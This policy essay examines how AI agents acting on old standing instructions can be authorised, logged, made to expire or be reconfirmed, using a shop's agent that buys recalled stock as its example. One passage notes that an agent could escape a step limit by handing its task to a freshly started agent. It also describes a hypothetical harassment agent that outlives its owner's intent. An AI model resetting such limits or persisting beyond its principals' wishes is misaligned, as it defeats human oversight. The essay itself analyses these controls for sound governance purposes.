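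Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping complete logs than cost. An agent that reads a shop's email will see customers' addresses, complaints and perhaps medical details, so a complete log amounts to a second copy of the inbox. A thief who broke into the vendor's log store could read the mail of every shop the vendor serves. Logs can also contain passwords and digital keys if nobody filters them out.

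The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as their purpose requires. The AI Act does not override this limit, because its six-month rule gives way to data protection law. But people's right under the GDPR to have their data erased does not cover data that an organisation needs to bring or defend legal claims. A vendor could therefore justify keeping the January instruction until the time for claims had passed, but it would struggle to justify keeping every email the agent had read for 2,000 shops in case of a lawsuit.

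The most important records for an old instruction are the owner's wording, its date, a list of edits and the names of the models. These are also the least intrusive records, because they contain little about anyone except the owner. A rule could require companies to keep them for years and let companies delete the contents of emails and web pages much sooner.

Vendors have another reason to delete early, which they are less likely to mention. A log of the agent reading a recall notice and then ordering the fluid would help the customer win a claim against the vendor. Because lawful deletion doesn't count as refusing to disclose evidence, a vendor that doubts its product is better off keeping logs only as long as the law requires. It would therefore be unwise to leave the only copy with the vendor. The agent could email the owner a dated copy of every standing instruction, much as consumers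 get a copy of a payment authorisation under Regulation E.

### Tying an act to its authorisation

Whoever runs a computer can usually change its ordinary logs. Engineers have two established tools for this problem, one of which is a digital signature. The owner's phone signs the instruction with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly that text. If somebody later changed "200 bottles" to "300 bottles", the check would fail.

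Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, a user who won't be present at a purchase signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, with conditions such as a price limit. When the agent buys, the seller and the payment company can check the purchase against the signed terms. A signed mandate from 10 January would have given the supplier and the owner the same text to refer to in their dispute. It would also have supported the supplier's case, since the order met every condition in it. The signature would prove that someone used the key to sign that text, but not that the owner still wanted the fluid in September.

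The other tool is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. Each new log entry *e*ₙ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

If the vendor altered the January entry, its fingerprint would change, and so would every later one. The vendor could recalculate the whole chain, so someone outside the company must hold a recent fingerprint for comparison. The September order could include the latest fingerprint, so that the supplier has a copy. Chains also make it easier to delete private material, because the vendor can erase an email and keep its fingerprint. If the shop still has the email, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm it is the one the agent read. However, a fingerprint of personal data may still count as personal data under the GDPR.

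Web browsers already use these tools at scale, relying on public logs built from linked fingerprints to detect improperly issued security certificates. But the tools protect an entry only after the software has made it. If a vendor never logs recall notices, its record will be intact but won't include them.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that technical proof of this kind doesn't answer the legal questions. Today's protocols can establish that an agent exists and that some system gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it, what legal authority it acted under, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The paper proposes a registry that links every AI agent to at least one identified person or company. Each agent would be governed by a "smart legal instrument", a legal document with a version that software can check, and the system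 would test each act against it at the time of the act.

For the shop, the owner's January instruction would become such an instrument, with the shop's name attached. On 15 September, the software would check the order against it and record the result. The instrument could also include a clause that applies the law in force on the day of the act. This clause is the most useful feature for old instructions, because a rule that took effect in June could stop an order in September without the owner doing anything. Because a manufacturer's recall is not itself a law, the check would catch it only if a law banned the sale of recalled goods and someone had connected the system to a list of recalls.

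The scheme would also have trouble establishing whether a grant of authority is valid. Software can confirm that the registered owner signed, but not that the owner had mental capacity, was acting freely or is still alive, unless someone reports a change. OpenClaw's automations recheck their tools' authority on every run, but they have the same limit.

Blycha and colleagues go too far in predicting that courts will be "overwhelmingly inadequate" to trace the evidence without infrastructure like theirs. An ordinary investigation may well fail when an agent passes work to dozens of others in different companies. But a case involving one purchasing agent, one owner and one order does not require a national registry. If somebody had kept a dated copy of the instruction, the vendor's version history and a list of what the agent opened, those records would settle most of the facts.

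The registry is also further from use than signatures or hash chains. The paper lists a formal specification, a threat model (an account of how attackers might defeat the system) and empirical validation among its open questions. It also says some agents and businesses will remain outside the framework.

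## Making old instructions expire or be confirmed again

Better records would have helped everyone argue about the September order, but they would not have stopped it. For that, the January instruction had to end or someone had to review it. Banks, brokers and hospitals already build some expiry or review into their standing orders. For AI agents, most such measures are still proposals or optional settings.

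### A limit on steps

Data crosses the internet in packets, which machines called routers pass from one to the next. A badly configured network could send a packet round in circles for ever, so each packet carries a number called its "time to live". Each router subtracts one from this number and discards the packet if the result is zero.

This is the model for Zittrain's proposal to limit how many steps an agent may take before a person revives it. In the interview with Zittrain and colleagues, he suggests that some kinds of agent could have more steps than others. The number would be visible, so anyone who came across an agent with a million steps left could ask what it was for.

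A step limit would work well against an agent that everyone has forgotten. Zittrain imagines someone with a grudge who spends $500 on an agent that harasses a named person wherever they appear online. The agent carries on even if the grudge fades. A step limit would end the harassment without anyone having to remember the agent.

The limit suits the shop less well. If the purchasing agent checks stock every hour and each check counts as a step, a limit of 1,000 would stop it after six weeks, in late February. A coding agent might use 1,000 steps in an afternoon. If only purchases counted, the shop might not reach the limit for decades. Steps measure how busy an agent is, but an instruction can go out of date while the agent does almost nothing, so a standing instruction needs an expiry date as well as a step limit. The 1981 specification for internet packets also defined time to live in seconds,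 although in practice it became a count of hops.

A limit is also harder to enforce on agents than on packets. Routers belong to many different organisations, and a packet cannot change its own number without their noticing. An agent's counter would normally sit in software that its vendor or owner controls. A vendor could enforce the limit on its own servers, but the owner of an OpenClaw agent could remove the limit. An agent that can start other agents could also hand its task to a new one, which would begin with a fresh count unless it inherited the old total.

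### Labels, and a reward for using them

Zittrain also proposes labelling an agent's network traffic to show that it comes from an agent and provide a way to reach the person or process behind it. He compares the label to a car's number plate, which anyone can report to the authorities but which doesn't show who is driving. To encourage labels, the law could cap the liability of those who use them. A pizza chain could then be more suspicious if an unlabelled agent ordered a thousand pizzas.

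Victims would pay for this reward. If the cap were $50,000 and a labelled agent did $100,000 of damage, the victim would bear half the loss. The cap would also appeal most to well-known vendors, which victims can already find and sue. It would do little to attract people who expect never to be caught, because they don't expect to pay damages anyway.

This kind of label also makes an agent traceable but doesn't make its instructions more current. A legislature could fix that by granting the cap only if the label showed when a person last confirmed the instruction. The supplier's software would then have read "10 January" on the September order and could have requested confirmation from the shop. A supplier that ignored such an old date might also find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed the shop still wanted the goods.

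Websites cannot reliably tell who or what is visiting. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* describes sites that block unwanted programs by name, after which the operators rename the programs. Loosemore (2026) reports in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, that some agents now sign their traffic. Others work through the user's own browser and look like ordinary logged-in customers.

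Loosemore therefore wants the receiving business to check any permission that an agent presents, including whether it has expired or been cancelled, and to limit the action itself. The business could set a spending cap, ask the person again before anything unusual or irreversible, and offer a way to undo the result. These limits work even if the agent carries no label. They fail if the business has no reason to think the action unusual, as with an order for 400 bottles from a cleaning supplier that often receives orders of that size.

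### Expiry dates that a machine can check

The mandates that users sign under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can carry an expiry date. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the user's advance permission into two mandates, one for the seller covering what the agent may buy and one for the payment companies covering what it may spend. The user approves both on a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model, which might misstate what the user is agreeing to. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* lists the limits a mandate can contain, including a budget, permitted sellers, a range of dates and rules on repeat purchases.

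The specification recommends, but doesn't require, the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. That works for the example in Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, in which a customer wants to buy a pair of limited-edition trainers for less than €250 when they are released next Tuesday, so the mandate can expire on Wednesday. The shop's task never finishes, because stock will always fall below 200 again, so the recommendation can't be used to set an expiry date for it.

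Open-ended tasks need a maximum period instead, such as Amazon's default of six months. That limit would have prevented the September order, but if stock had run low on 30 June, the agent would still have bought recalled fluid under a valid mandate. An expiry date limits how long an outdated instruction can do harm, but it doesn't prevent harm before that date.

The card networks are helping to turn AP2 into a common standard. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for working to replace passwords. The unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu reports that Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group, which is also drawing on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework. Both networks also have their own schemes, Mastercard Agent Pay and Visa Intelligent Commerce, which replace the card number with a digital token for the agent to use.

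Tokens can expire, but an expiry date can easily lose its effect, as happened with payment cards. A card's expiry used to interrupt forgotten subscriptions because the customer had to type in the new details. Visa and Mastercard now run services that send those details to merchants automatically, so customers avoid missed payments but lose a reason to reconsider the subscription.

Expiry makes someone reconsider an instruction only if a person has to renew it. Many of the credentials that connect agents to email and other services expire after about an hour, and the software then obtains new ones without asking anybody. Some services withdraw access after months without use, but an agent that checks stock every hour will never be inactive for that long.

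### Lists of running agents, and who inherits them

Nobody can renew or cancel an instruction they don't know about. Zittrain points out that no inventory records where AI models are in use, who set them up or what those people expected. He compares the models to asbestos, which was very useful to builders but hard for later owners to locate. Kolt argues that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure, partly to make the agents visible.

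A company could keep its own inventory of each instruction's wording, date, access and last confirmation. Vendors could fill in much of this automatically, though each would know only about its own product, and the inventory would still omit agents that employees run on personal accounts. Listing an agent also doesn't stop it. Zittrain observes that the US military tracks space junk but nobody is responsible for removing it. Each entry therefore needs a named person who can switch the agent off.

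That person may leave. For ordinary computer accounts, the catalogue of security controls for federal systems from NIST, the US standards agency, already requires organisations to review accounts regularly, tell account managers when a user leaves or changes jobs, and disable accounts that no longer belong to anyone. Singapore's framework for AI agents recommends that each agent have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent or user, according to Mayer Brown (2026). This would make these reviews easier to carry out for agents.

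Disabling a departing employee's account stops their forgotten agents, but it may also stop one that the business depends on. In a proper handover, a successor reads each instruction and either cancels it or adopts it under their own credentials. This takes time, and a new manager who inherits forty tasks will be tempted to adopt them all without reading them.

A private user has no IT department to do this after they die. Since 2013, Google has let users name contacts it will notify if their account is inactive for a period they choose, between three and 18 months. But an agent's own activity in the account may make a dead owner look alive. A safer test would require something only a person can do, such as answering a message on a phone, and would alert a relative or business partner if no answer came. This would fail if the user had never named anyone to alert.

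### Notice that the model has changed

Only the vendor, or its model supplier, knows in advance that a new model is coming. Model companies commonly announce retirements to the developers who build on their models, but a shop owner does not receive those announcements.

A 2019 EU directive on digital content and services gives European consumers some protection. If a trader changes a continuing digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised, it must tell the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the trader must tell the consumer in advance, and the consumer can generally end the contract within 30 days. The directive doesn't cover business customers, so it would not have helped the shop in March.

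A notice that the agent now runs on a better model would not have helped the owner. The vendor could instead run each saved instruction through the old and new models in a series of test situations, including a recall, without letting either model buy anything. If the agents of 40 out of 2,000 shops behaved differently, the vendor could show those 40 owners what had changed and ask whether to continue. This method would miss changes that appear only in untested situations.

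### What official guidance asks for

In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Agentic AI and consumers*, which includes a hypothetical case of an agent that manages a household's shopping, subscriptions and finances. The safeguards include mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, alerts before high-impact or irreversible decisions, and clear liability if the agent goes beyond its instructions. The CMA does not ask for expiry dates or regular reconfirmation.

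An agent that didn't know about the recall could follow all of this and still place the September order, because restocking within the owner's limit looks routine, not high-risk.

Parliament has come closer to requiring regular reconfirmation for subscriptions. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for reminders to consumers, generally at least every six months. For a paid AI agent, though, the reminder would cover the subscription fee, not the tasks the agent was carrying out.

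The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the CMA and the British regulators for finance, data protection and communications, has since issued further guidance. Its *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Its *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), sent to ministers on 16 November, sets out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

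Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May. According to Mayer Brown, it advises companies to define checkpoints that need human approval, audit agents regularly and monitor them in real time. Companies should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Users should learn what the agent can do, what data it can reach and what their own responsibilities are, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Of these measures, regular audits are the most likely to catch an old instruction, provided that the auditor compares the instruction with current facts as well as checking that the agent obeyed it.

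In the United States, the most specific advice so far comes from security agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with American and other allied cyber agencies in May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* summarises its advice as gradual deployment, rigorous monitoring, human approval for high-risk actions and "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Least privilege is especially useful for old instructions because it limits the damage an agent can do even if nobody looks at it again. NIST began work on standards for AI agents in early 2026, including how agents should prove their identity and authority.

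Most of this is guidance, not law, but a court could still use it as evidence of what a careful business does.

### People who click yes, and agents that stop

There is a strong case for asking users to confirm old instructions. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* cites a warning in the Mills Review, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, that consumers may find it difficult to undo decisions an agent made without human checkpoints. But people who see many requests stop reading them. Zittrain thinks software should check with the user before acting, yet calls this "not a solution". He gives the example of an app that shows a dancing hamster and asks for a list of permissions, which people grant because they want to see the hamster.

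Doctors do much the same with more serious warnings. In a 2006 review of computerised prescribing, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct. But the habit of overriding irrelevant alerts also affects how clinicians respond to important ones. The CMA adds that long reliance on an agent may make people worse at noticing its errors, so the owner may be less able to answer well in September than in January.

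A careless answer could also hurt the owner legally. Suppose the vendor had asked in August whether to continue, and the owner had clicked yes without thinking. The supplier and the vendor could then avoid blame by pointing to an instruction given two months after the recall, even though the click had made no one safer from the fluid.

A better request would include new information. "You last confirmed this order in January. The manufacturer recalled the product in June" is much harder to approve by habit than "Continue?" But the agent has to find the recall before it can write that request, and once it has, it should probably pause the order immediately.

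If the user doesn't answer a request to confirm an old instruction, the agent can carry on, which defeats the purpose of asking, or stop, which can also do harm. In December 2018, millions of O2 customers in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day because a digital certificate in Ericsson's network software had expired. An agent that stopped ordering medicine for a care home, or paying for somebody's insurance, could cause more harm. What the agent does when nobody answers should therefore depend on the task. A shop's purchasing agent can stop after two unanswered reminders, but one that orders medicine should continue for a while and telephone someone.

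Frequent expiry also encourages people to automate the renewal. Browser makers and certificate issuers have agreed to cut the maximum life of a website's certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029, and few organisations will renew by hand that often. Automation suits certificates because a machine can check who controls a website, but it can't check whether the shop owner still wants the fluid.

### How often to ask

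Learned Hand's formula helps decide whether a single check is worth making, and a similar calculation suggests how often to repeat it. The model below is an original illustration with invented figures, and nobody has tested it on real users.

Suppose each confirmation costs *c* in time and attention. Circumstances change *r* times a year on average, and an outdated instruction then loses money at a rate of *s* a year until the next confirmation. If the user confirms every *T* years, asking costs *c*/*T* a year. A change is about equally likely at any point between two confirmations, so the instruction stays outdated for *T*/2 on average. The expected loss is therefore about *rsT*/2 a year, and the total cost is:

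*c*/*T* + *rsT*/2

Asking more often raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rs*))

With *c* = $5, *r* = 0.5 and *s* = $2,000, the best interval is 0.1 year, or about five weeks.

| Ask every | Yearly cost of asking | Expected yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | $260 | $10 | $270 |
| Five weeks | $50 | $49 | $99 |
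| Three months | $20 | $120 | $140 |
| Six months | $10 | $230 | $240 |
| Year | $5 | $426 | $431 |

The losses in the table are slightly below *rsT*/2, especially for the longer intervals, because an instruction that is already out of date cannot go out of date again. The exact interval matters little, since asking every ten weeks instead of every five adds only about a quarter to the total. Because of the square root, an instruction that could lose money four times as fast needs confirming only twice as often.

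The model assumes that users always notice when something has changed. If they notice only half the time, the formula gives an interval of about three weeks, and being asked that often may make them even less attentive. Suppose people notice half of all changes when asked every five weeks, but 90% when asked every three months. Asking every three months is then better, because the total cost is $173 a year rather than about $200.

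It also assumes that an unanswered request does no harm. If one request in twenty goes unanswered and the agent then stops, at a cost of $300, each request costs an extra $15 on average. That raises *c* to $20 and the best interval to ten weeks.

Losses seldom build up steadily, either. An outdated reorder instruction costs nothing until the agent buys something, and then it may cost $4,800 at once. If the shop buys the fluid four times a year, asking before every order costs $20 a year and leaves little time for anything to change between the answer and the purchase. With these figures, asking before each order is cheaper than asking every five weeks as long as the shop places no more than about 20 orders a year. Changes are also irregular, so the agent should ask when there is a recall or a new model, regardless of the schedule.

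*s* also depends on whose losses it includes. An owner who chooses the interval will count the shop's money but may leave out injuries to customers. If those injuries add $6,000 a year to the expected loss from an outdated instruction, *s* rises to $8,000 and the best interval falls to about 18 days. The owner has a financial reason to use the higher figure only if the law makes the shop pay for the injuries.
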